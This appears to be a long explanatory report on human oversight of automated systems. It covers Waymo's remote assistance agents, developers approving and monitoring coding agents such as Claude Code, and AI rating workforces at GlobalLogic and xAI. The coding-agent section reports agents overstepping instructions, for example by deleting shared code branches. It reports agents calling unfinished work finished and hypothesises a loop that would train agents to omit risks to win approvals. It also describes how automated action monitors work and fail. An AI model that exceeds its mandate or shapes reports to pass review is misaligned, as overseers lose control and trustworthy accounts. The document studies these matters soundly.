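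Applicants for Waymo's remote jobs need a driving licence and five years of clean driving, and must pass background and drug checks as well as tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Trainees practise on recordings of real events, work under supervision on the live tools, and must pass a separate test for each type of request before they can answer it. Agents recertify every six months. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they complete more training.

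Remote agents' work is also easier to score than a test operator's, because each request produces an answer that someone can check later. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and team leads coach agents monthly using a sample of past requests. Measuring speed makes sense when a car is waiting, but it could encourage agents to answer before they are sure.

Waymo's remote work is in some ways closer to annotation than to the live oversight done by Uber's test operator. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a question that could have come from a labelling guideline. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No",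 and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. It hit nobody. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

The car had correctly stopped and sent a sensible query, but the remote agent's wrong answer made the outcome worse. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained the mistake. Annotation projects would often get a second opinion on an item like this. Waymo could do the same while adding little delay, since the car has already stopped, although a blurred image could mislead both agents.

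Waiting for requests has a more basic weakness, because the software has to recognise that it needs help. Uber's car in Tempe did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for a remote agent to do anything useful. Waymo says that its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions, which the car has to do alone. The company therefore relies on software to notice danger, so nobody has to watch the road for long periods. Whether that is safer depends on how good the software is. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This suggests that its software can notice and respond to danger far better than Uber's 2018 system.

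### What senators and regulators object to

The objections come from both parties. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) names Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, as another critic of the use of staff in the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey set out his case in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Markey's first complaint is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo replied that the number is a trade secret and would be misleading, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. But Waymo also withheld another figure Markey had asked for, the share of requests that led to human input that changed the car's plan, which would address the concern about misleading people.

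Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with overseas agents. Markey argues that a Philippine driving licence doesn't show knowledge of American road rules, and that signals take longer to arrive from abroad. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local rules, and that network quality matters more than distance. The objection about delay seems weaker. An extra tenth of a second would matter to someone steering a car, but it adds little to an answer that takes several seconds, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research has found a dangerous threshold for remote advice. Knowledge of local rules matters more, since the agent may have to decide whether a manoeuvre is legal. But the agent who made the school bus mistake was in Michigan, so moving the work to the United States would not have prevented it.

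Markey's office also warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of cars. Waymo says that agents can't drive the cars, that it encrypts and restricts their access, and that the software rejects unsafe advice. The school bus incident weakens the last assurance, because the software acted on a wrong answer. It doesn't show that an agent could make a car swerve or hit someone, since the software would have to allow this despite contrary evidence from the car's sensors.

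Seventy agents may be enough when requests arrive at random, but not when thousands of cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused more than 1,500 driverless-car stoppages, according to the union SEIU California, and some emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. If 70 agents had to handle 1,500 stopped cars at two minutes each, the last car would wait about 43 minutes.

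The union sponsored a California bill in response. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the bill would require at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars, and all of these workers would need to be in the United States and hold a California licence. For Waymo's whole February fleet, that ratio would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Companies opposed the bill, calling many of its requirements arbitrary and unworkable. A fixed ratio would help in a power cut, but on an ordinary day most of those people would have very little to do, bringing back some of the boredom that Waymo's system avoids. Reserve staff that the company can call in quickly might handle the surge at lower cost.

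### How the two jobs compare

| | Uber's test operator, 2018 | Waymo's remote agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Continuous watching, with long periods when nothing happens | Short bursts after a request |
| Time pressure | Two to four seconds to notice the danger and respond | Usually seconds to answer, while the car stays in control or pulls over |
| Authority | Full control of steering and brakes | Advice that the software can reject; a senior team can move a stopped car at 2 mph |
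| Vehicles per person | One | About 43 in the fleet for each agent on duty, but one request at a time |

The last row helps explain why companies prefer the second arrangement. Someone who must watch the road continuously can oversee only one car, so labour costs grow with the fleet. Agents who answer requests can together cover thousands of cars, and Waymo says requests per mile have been falling.

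The two jobs also call for different recruits. Uber needed people who could stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, which it could not judge from a licence and a three-week course. Waymo needs people who can interpret an unfamiliar scene quickly and admit when they can't tell what it shows. A careful annotator might do well in the Waymo job and still make a poor test operator, though neither company has published results for people who have done both.

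## Live oversight of software agents: people who approve and monitor actions

Most people who oversee software agents do it on top of another job. A programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault in a website, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, often for dozens of steps. The programmer has to make sure none of those steps does damage. Unlike Uber's test operator or Waymo's remote agents, the programmer is also the customer, so they want the task finished but also have to decide when to delay it.

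Much of the research is about programmers, who adopted agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of developers in a small April 2026 survey used agents, compared with 31% in a larger 2025 survey.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve an agent's actions one at a time, watch its log and interrupt it, or review the finished work. Each method requires knowing the task, the errors agents tend to make, and what an action will do.

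| | Approving actions | Watching the log | Reviewing finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Whether this step is part of what the user asked for | What the plan was and how far the agent has got | What good work looks like, including needs nobody wrote down |
| Typical errors | Doing more than the user asked | Drifting from the plan or repeating a failed step | Plausible code that doesn't work, or missing parts that the agent reports as finished |
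| Consequences | What the command will change, and whether anyone can undo it | How soon the next step could do damage | What other software depends on the result |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case that requires all three kinds of knowledge. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code used to try out changes). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. To catch this, an approver would have to know that the user might have meant only the branches on their own computer, that agents tend to interpret vague requests too broadly, and that the deletion could destroy colleagues' work.

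Approval requests often don't make clear what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination, which is the problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses. For instance, an agent might have permission to read customer records and to send email, but emailing the records to a stranger would leak them.

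In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who approves actions is a gate and one who monitors them is a switch. Reviewing finished code is a gate for the code, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting or sending something while writing it. Monitoring can also be too slow, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found incidents in which agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react.

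Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Claude Code returns to manual approval if the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Programmers who keep the default therefore approve fewer actions and rely more on watching and reviewing the agent's work.

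### What experienced developers do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and used it to work out a plan, usually in small pieces they could test separately.

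The developers rarely watched an agent at work, probably because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When they noticed trouble, it was often through an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway worked so poorly that one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Developers did most of their checking at the end, using four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the results for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake,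 just as two annotators can.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the shortcuts can fail without warning. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

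All 17 interviewees used agents frequently, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Their tasks were fairly small. Watching may matter more for developers who now leave agents running for hours.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than hurried habits. They say extended use of agents weakens a person's attention, understanding of what the agent is doing, and ability to recognise bad work, because the person approves a long stream of mostly sound actions, takes less part in the work, and gets less practice at it. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so any such effect has plenty of time to develop.

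The most direct evidence concerns approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered at least 50 requests.

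Fatigue could explain that decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Some may not have understood it, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

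Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but careful users would approve about as many if nearly all were harmless. Users reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that they engage more with a whole proposal than with a single command. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a fault in the plan.

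Much of the remaining evidence on approval fatigue is self-reported. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative.

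Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but a single survey can't show what caused it.

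The second part of the argument concerns situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing and what that implies. The supporting experiments mostly studied older automation, such as the supervision of unmanned vehicles. Much of the evidence on coding agents is again self-reported. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues struggled even to change a font size because the agent had written the code.

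Controlled studies show that keeping track of an agent is hard. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people who reviewed a record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. Mitchell and colleagues' argument requires that people get worse at keeping track of agents the longer they oversee them, which this finding doesn't show.

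Skill loss has the weakest direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity. Neither involved overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone spots faults. A better test would measure how well programmers find faults unaided, before and after a year of working mainly through agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such test, so skill loss among people who oversee agents remains a plausible inference.

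### How habits change with experience

Experienced users let software agents run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt them more, so using agents doesn't simply make people passive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong.

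However, users do not always interrupt because they have caught a fault. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of interruptions, the reason was that Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so part of the change may reflect who stays. The figures show that experienced users remain active, but do not measure how many harmful actions they catch.

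### When careless approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop between tired overseers and the agents they oversee. Developers often evaluate agents by how users respond, and may use those responses in training. A tired overseer might approve a weak plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one might not. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People then scrutinise those plans less, which makes their next approvals an even weaker sign of quality.

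Suppose an agent can present the same sound plan with or without a list of its risks. Alert overseers approve both versions 90% of the time. Tired overseers approve the version that lists the risks 80% of the time, because the warnings make them hesitate, and the other version 95% of the time. If half of the overseers are tired, the overall approval rate is 85% with the list and 92.5% without it. Training on those approvals would teach the agent to leave out the risks, although the plan is no better without them.

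The loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". They cite evidence that people prefer fluent and agreeable answers, but they don't document the whole loop in a working product. Whether it occurs depends on how developers use the data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as proof of what users want, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A developer could weaken the loop by independently checking a sample of approved actions before training on any of them.

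### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These differences make adapting harder but don't rule it out, and the habits of experienced Claude Code users may be an early form of adaptation.

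Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that an explanation helps only someone alert and skilled enough to question it, so no interface can make up for an exhausting session or an unqualified overseer. One result from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this argument. An interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

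Mitchell and colleagues also respond to a more ambitious objection, that oversight will become unnecessary once agents reliably do what people want. They argue that such reliability depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on people's preferences can solve the problem, since people tend to prefer the fluent answers that make them less vigilant.

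These replies don't fully answer the challenge from Anthropic's experiment. Human approval could become obsolete even if agents remain imperfect, because an automatic checker only has to do better than the people who now click "approve". In the experiment, the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed.

The checker sometimes wrongly treats a user as having consented to a dangerous action, a mistake that a well-informed person could catch. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude Code overstepping its instructions, Anthropic found that the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged consent, which the user can judge best. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

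### Eight tutors over three months

Even an alert and skilled overseer may stop trying if the work seems pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed past conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on at least five a week. This was not live oversight of a software agent, but few studies follow the same overseers for so long in their normal jobs.

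The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive. They didn't know whether their comments changed anything, and they had no shared idea of how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed making opposite judgements in different chats.

In week nine, the researchers introduced a new interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a page for sharing interesting cases gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, with some reason, since the researchers had used them to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't replace a visible link between an overseer's work and its effects. An interface also can't define how the assistant should behave, so someone in charge has to set that standard, much as an annotation project needs a guideline.

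The study had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It didn't measure whether they caught more faults. Its evidence concerns motivation, one of four conditions for effective oversight that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work. The others are the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, and self-control, which fatigue can undermine. Approving an agent's actions can strain motivation in a similar way, because blocking a harmful command leaves no visible result.

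### When one action in a thousand is harmful

Rare faults make the job harder, even for an excellent overseer. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the overseer catches 95% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The table compares this with a balanced test in which half of 1,000 actions are harmful and the same overseer has the same two rates.

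| | Live work | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 500 |
| Sound actions | 99,900 | 500 |
| Harmful actions flagged (95%) | 95 | 475 |
| Sound actions flagged (2%) | 1,998 | 10 |
| Total alarms | 2,093 | 485 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 97.9% |

In live work, about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. If each takes five minutes to investigate, the overseer spends 174 hours to find 95 harmful actions. The overseer and everyone waiting for the agent learn that a suspicion is nearly always wrong, so the easy response is to investigate less.

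Scoring overseers by their share of correct decisions will make this worse, because the careful overseer judges 98.0% of actions correctly, while someone who approves everything without looking is correct on 99.9%.

A good score on balanced data is therefore weak evidence that an annotator would do well at live oversight. A balanced test contains so few sound actions that false alarms hardly affect the score, and a short test can't measure the false alarm rate. With 50 sound actions, a person with a 2% false alarm rate has a 36% chance of raising no false alarms, and a person with a 0.2% rate has a 90% chance, so the two could easily get the same score. In live work, the second person would raise about 200 false alarms, compared with 1,998 for the first, and nearly a third of the second person's alarms would be real. By contrast, raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would catch only five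 more harmful actions.

A balanced test also affects how closely people examine each action. They have much more reason to look closely when they have just seen several harmful actions than when they have approved 900 sound ones in a row. The same person may therefore have a lower hit rate in live work than the 95% measured in a test.

Showing overseers fewer actions could help more than finding better overseers. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, which would be 800 of the 100,000 actions in the example. If the overseer reviewed only those 800, and they included all 100 harmful actions, the same hit and false alarm rates would produce 95 real alarms and only 14 false ones. In practice, some harmful actions would fall outside the 800, so an employer would have to weigh the missed harm against the attention saved.

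## One workforce for many tasks: Google's outside raters and xAI's tutors

Programmers who oversee an agent do human-in-the-loop work as part of an existing profession. Other people do it for a living, and their employer may move them from rating answers to checking facts or labelling violent videos as demand changes. Four problems can arise in such a workforce. Workers may lack the knowledge a task requires, or their instructions may conflict or keep changing. Managers may also apply one task's speed target to another task it doesn't suit, or give disturbing material to people who never agreed to see it. Each problem needs its own remedy, since hiring better-qualified people won't fix poor instructions.

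All four problems come up in the accounts of people who rated Google products through an outside contractor, GlobalLogic. Elon Musk's company xAI, which employed its "AI tutors" directly, tried to solve the first by replacing generalists with specialists. Most public information about both workforces comes from journalists, a union and the workers, and nobody has published measurements of how good the work was.

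### From search results to Gemini

For years, "generalist raters" at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, checked Google's search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Kirn Gill, who does similar work for another contractor, Telus, describes the job in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the results by page quality and how well they meet the user's needs.

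In 2023 GlobalLogic added a group of "super raters" to work on Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Most had a master's degree or a doctorate. Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school teacher, was one of the first 25, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). He started in May 2023. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and using staffing agencies to find more. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation.

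Between them, Google's raters and people in similar jobs describe five main tasks.

| Task | Kind of work | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers or search results | Preference rating | Judging what would help someone else |
| Rewriting poor answers and drafting instructions for the model | Annotation | Clear writing and knowledge of the subject |
| Checking facts | Annotation | Time to find and read sources |
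| Trying to make the model fail | Red-teaming | Persistence and original ideas |
| Labelling violent, hateful or sexual material | Annotation | Consistent judgement, and willingness to see it |

No worker describes doing all five. Levario graded and rewrote answers and drafted instructions, while a worker for Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, checked facts all day. GlobalLogic's raters also tested Gemini's responses, but the clearest account of trying to defeat a model comes from a former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Some people moved between tasks. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging answers for accuracy, tone and grammar, but her assignments changed without warning. She now does different tasks each day that have little to do with those skills.

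Raters with higher degrees earned more but didn't necessarily do different work. Fraizer reports that generalists started at $16 an hour and super raters at $20 or more for the same kind of work. A rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but only one task had separated the experts from everyone else.

### The end of skipping

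Until December 2024, Google told raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip tasks that required it. Google then reversed the rule, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping a task had been to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better".

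Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A rater who knows no medicine can tell whether a medical answer is well organised. Coyne's advice to have different people judge accuracy and tone supports dividing the work this way, as long as the developer keeps the two judgements separate.

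Suppose raters without medical training read 100 clear, well-organised answers about heart drugs, and 20 contain a dangerous error that only a clinician would notice. The raters give all 100 high marks. Those marks are correct if Google records them as a measure of clarity, but if it merges them into a single quality score, 20 dangerous answers count as good. The rater's note prevents this only if someone uses it to separate the scores, and Google didn't explain in its statement what happens to the notes. The ratings have no direct effect on the model, but a developer that mismeasures its model may still release it too soon or fix the wrong fault.

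The old rule had weaknesses too. Raters could use it to avoid hard work, and a prompt that everyone skipped would never get a rating. It also depended on raters knowing the limits of their knowledge. An evaluator at Cynet, another GlobalLogic subcontractor, complained that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause, and called the claim "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline concluded, on limited evidence, that ginkgo probably helps. The evaluator had good reason to worry about patients treating themselves, but someone that certain would have seen no reason to skip the task under either rule.

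Raters elsewhere also report doing work they weren't prepared for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers at 28 companies between April and July 2025. They reported that 87% "regularly" received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, but that figure includes people who said it happened about once a month. The share who said it happened at least several times a week was 46%. The organisers recruited volunteers through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The survey shows that the problem exists at several companies but not how common it is.

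The change to the skip rule is good evidence that Google stopped matching some prompts to raters' knowledge. It is less clear whether the ratings got worse as a result. Testing that would require giving the same prompts to experts and to raters who would previously have skipped them, and even experts often disagree about which answer is better.

### Instructions with gaps

Many workers complain more about their instructions than about the difficulty of the work. An AI fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Careful workers can't compensate for rules that change while they are applying them, because early labels will follow one version and later labels another, and the difference will look like inconsistency.

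A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to be 97% accurate while working from documents that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. That can be impossible. If the guidelines don't cover 10% of the answers, a rater who guesses correctly on half of those and makes no other mistakes is only 95% accurate. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic also held its content moderators to 97%, but forbade them from asking each other too many questions. Discussion is one of the main ways annotators discover that they read a rule differently, so the restriction made the target harder to reach.

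Quality tests can have similar gaps. A Telus worker said his employer scored people every week on quality control tasks but trained them only on ordinary cases. Just 14% of survey respondents found it completely clear what results they needed to stay in good standing, and workers who don't know what their employer is measuring can't easily correct their mistakes.

These accounts show gaps and frequent changes, but they only suggest that the instructions for different tasks interfered with one another. This is plausible because a rater who switches several times a day between sets of priorities, such as the two OpenAI used for InstructGPT, might apply the wrong set. An employer could check for this by comparing error rates just after a switch with those later in a session, but no published account of these workforces includes such a comparison.

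### Five minutes a task

Complaints about speed predate the super raters' layoffs. In 2023, contractors at Appen and Accenture were reviewing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. By 2025, 69% of the workers in the union's survey had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short for accurate work.

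The Digitive fact-checker had five minutes per task. Another Digitive worker said the manager in charge of rating projects for Google had told staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the company had not yet secured the project. This is evidence of pressure to work faster, but to establish that the time limits themselves were shrinking, we would need the limits for the same task at two dates.

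Time pressure can lead raters to rely on the model they are checking. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini wrote a false claim and then confirmed it, the rater would approve the error. Google would then have paid for a rating that looked like human agreement but added no independent check.

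Pay can reinforce the pressure. One Telus worker described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that might last three hours. The worker believed that the company paid only for the allotted time. If so, workers who took longer to be thorough would do the extra work unpaid. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, someone who spent ten minutes on the video would earn $1.17 instead of $2.33.

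A timer suits red-teaming even less. The former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model fail and was paid nothing if it didn't. Most ratings take a fairly predictable amount of time, but nobody can predict how long finding a new fault will take. Two hours without a success still gives the developer some information about the model. Paying nothing for unsuccessful attempts encourages workers to choose easy attacks or submit doubtful ones.

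Outlier controlled two very different tasks, rating and red-teaming, with strict time limits. The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that managers carried a particular target over from one task to the other. They may instead have chosen the two-hour limit specifically for red-teaming and chosen badly.

### Who agreed to see the material

Consent is a separate issue from skill, because a person can be good at labelling violent material and still not want to do it. Rachael Sawyer, who joined GlobalLogic in spring 2024, worked on a project that trained Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic sent her a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She decided not to sign it. The company seems not to have pressed her further, but her working conditions stayed the same.

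A Cynet worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that for a long time raters had "no choice" about entering queues that included mutilation, suicide and the sexual abuse of children. Later they were told they had to sign a form agreeing to sensitive topics. Raters at GlobalLogic made a similar complaint in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, which says the forms contained implicit threats to their jobs.

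Not everyone had this experience. In the survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and most workers said they could opt out or move to another project. But 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. One Telus worker, who had watched videos of people dying and animals being tortured, said that opting out of such material might leave no tasks to do.

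Google's December 2024 skip rule still let raters skip harmful content that required a consent form, which shows that the company recognised a need for consent. But a form gives workers little protection if it arrives after they have started the work or if refusing it means losing their income. The accounts are fairly strong evidence that some workers had no real choice, but weaker evidence that recruiters concealed what the work involved. Raters told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that recruiters had misled them, but that could refer to pay, hours or something else.

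### The layoffs of August 2025

GlobalLogic had about 1,800 Google raters in January 2025. It laid off hundreds in the first months of the year and had about 1,400 by May. In August it laid off more than 200 people without warning. Lauzon received his termination email on 15 August. He asked for a reason and heard only that there was a "ramp-down on the project".

Workers suspected two other reasons. One was automation, because internal documents that WIRED reported on suggested that GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could do the raters' job. Such a system could explain the ramp-down. A Digitive worker on Google projects also said that raters had rated AI tasks that were about rating AI tasks, and AI judges were already replacing people elsewhere. But a company can develop a replacement without yet relying on it, so the documents don't prove that automation caused these cuts.

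The other suspected reason was retaliation for organising. In January, Levario and other union members sent their colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic restricted the use of its social channels two weeks later and dismissed Levario in February. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise. The timing gives some support to the claim that Levario's dismissal was retaliation. Showing that retaliation also drove the August layoffs would require figures on how many union members lost their jobs and how many kept them.

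Google said that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions, and that it audits its suppliers. This arrangement matters for quality as well as employment law, because Google's guidance determined which prompts raters could skip, while other companies hired and paid them. A rater who complained about an impossible task might therefore find that no single employer could fix it.

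None of these explanations involves poor work by the raters, so the layoffs provide little evidence about whether a mixed workforce performs worse than separate ones.

### xAI's overnight tests

xAI had more direct control over its tutors, who label data and explain it so that the company's chatbot, Grok, can learn from it. They made up its largest team, with about 1,500 people. On Thursday 11 September 2025, xAI asked them to complete a series of tests by the next morning, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which summarises a report by Business Insider. The tests covered areas such as coding, finance and medicine, and xAI said it would use them to sort tutors by their strengths and interests.

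On Friday night, xAI dismissed at least 500 people. It wrote in an email, "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". Generalists had done a range of tasks, such as annotating videos and writing. The dismissed workers lost access to xAI's systems at once but would be paid until their contract ended or 30 November. In a post dated 13 September, xAI promised to "immediately" make its specialist team ten times larger.

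The tests can't have decided whether most tutors kept their jobs. More than 200 tutors completed them, and about 1,000 stayed. If the final number of completed tests was close to 200, about 800 or more of those who stayed had not finished them. xAI must have also used other information, perhaps including job titles and past work, or largely made its decisions beforehand.

A subject test can show that someone understands accounting, but not that they apply a guideline consistently or know when to question it. An overnight deadline also favours people who are free that evening. xAI had hired about 700 tutors since February, so roughly half of the team had probably been there for at least seven months. A careful review of those tutors' past work would have been a better guide to their performance than a few hours of testing.

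### Specialists, then a pause

xAI used the word "specialist" broadly. Its openings in September 2025 included medicine, web design, video games and data science, according to People Matters. In early 2026 it also looked for accountants, scientists and comedians. By March it was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reported. They were to teach Grok tasks such as dividing a large, risky corporate loan among several lenders and investing in the debt of failing companies. The argument for specialists is strong here, because a generalist could not tell whether Grok's financial reasoning was sound or merely sounded professional.

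On 3 June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the recruitment had stopped. The pause was meant to be temporary. Bhowmik's summary of the Bloomberg story, *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026), reports that xAI's human resources department could not keep up with the number of applicants. The managers in charge of training in finance and in medicine, law and science had also left.

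This suggests an administrative bottleneck rather than disappointment with the specialists' work. Generalists can all take much the same test, but bankers, doctors and comedians each need a different one, marked by someone qualified. Losing the people who run those teams makes the testing harder to organize.

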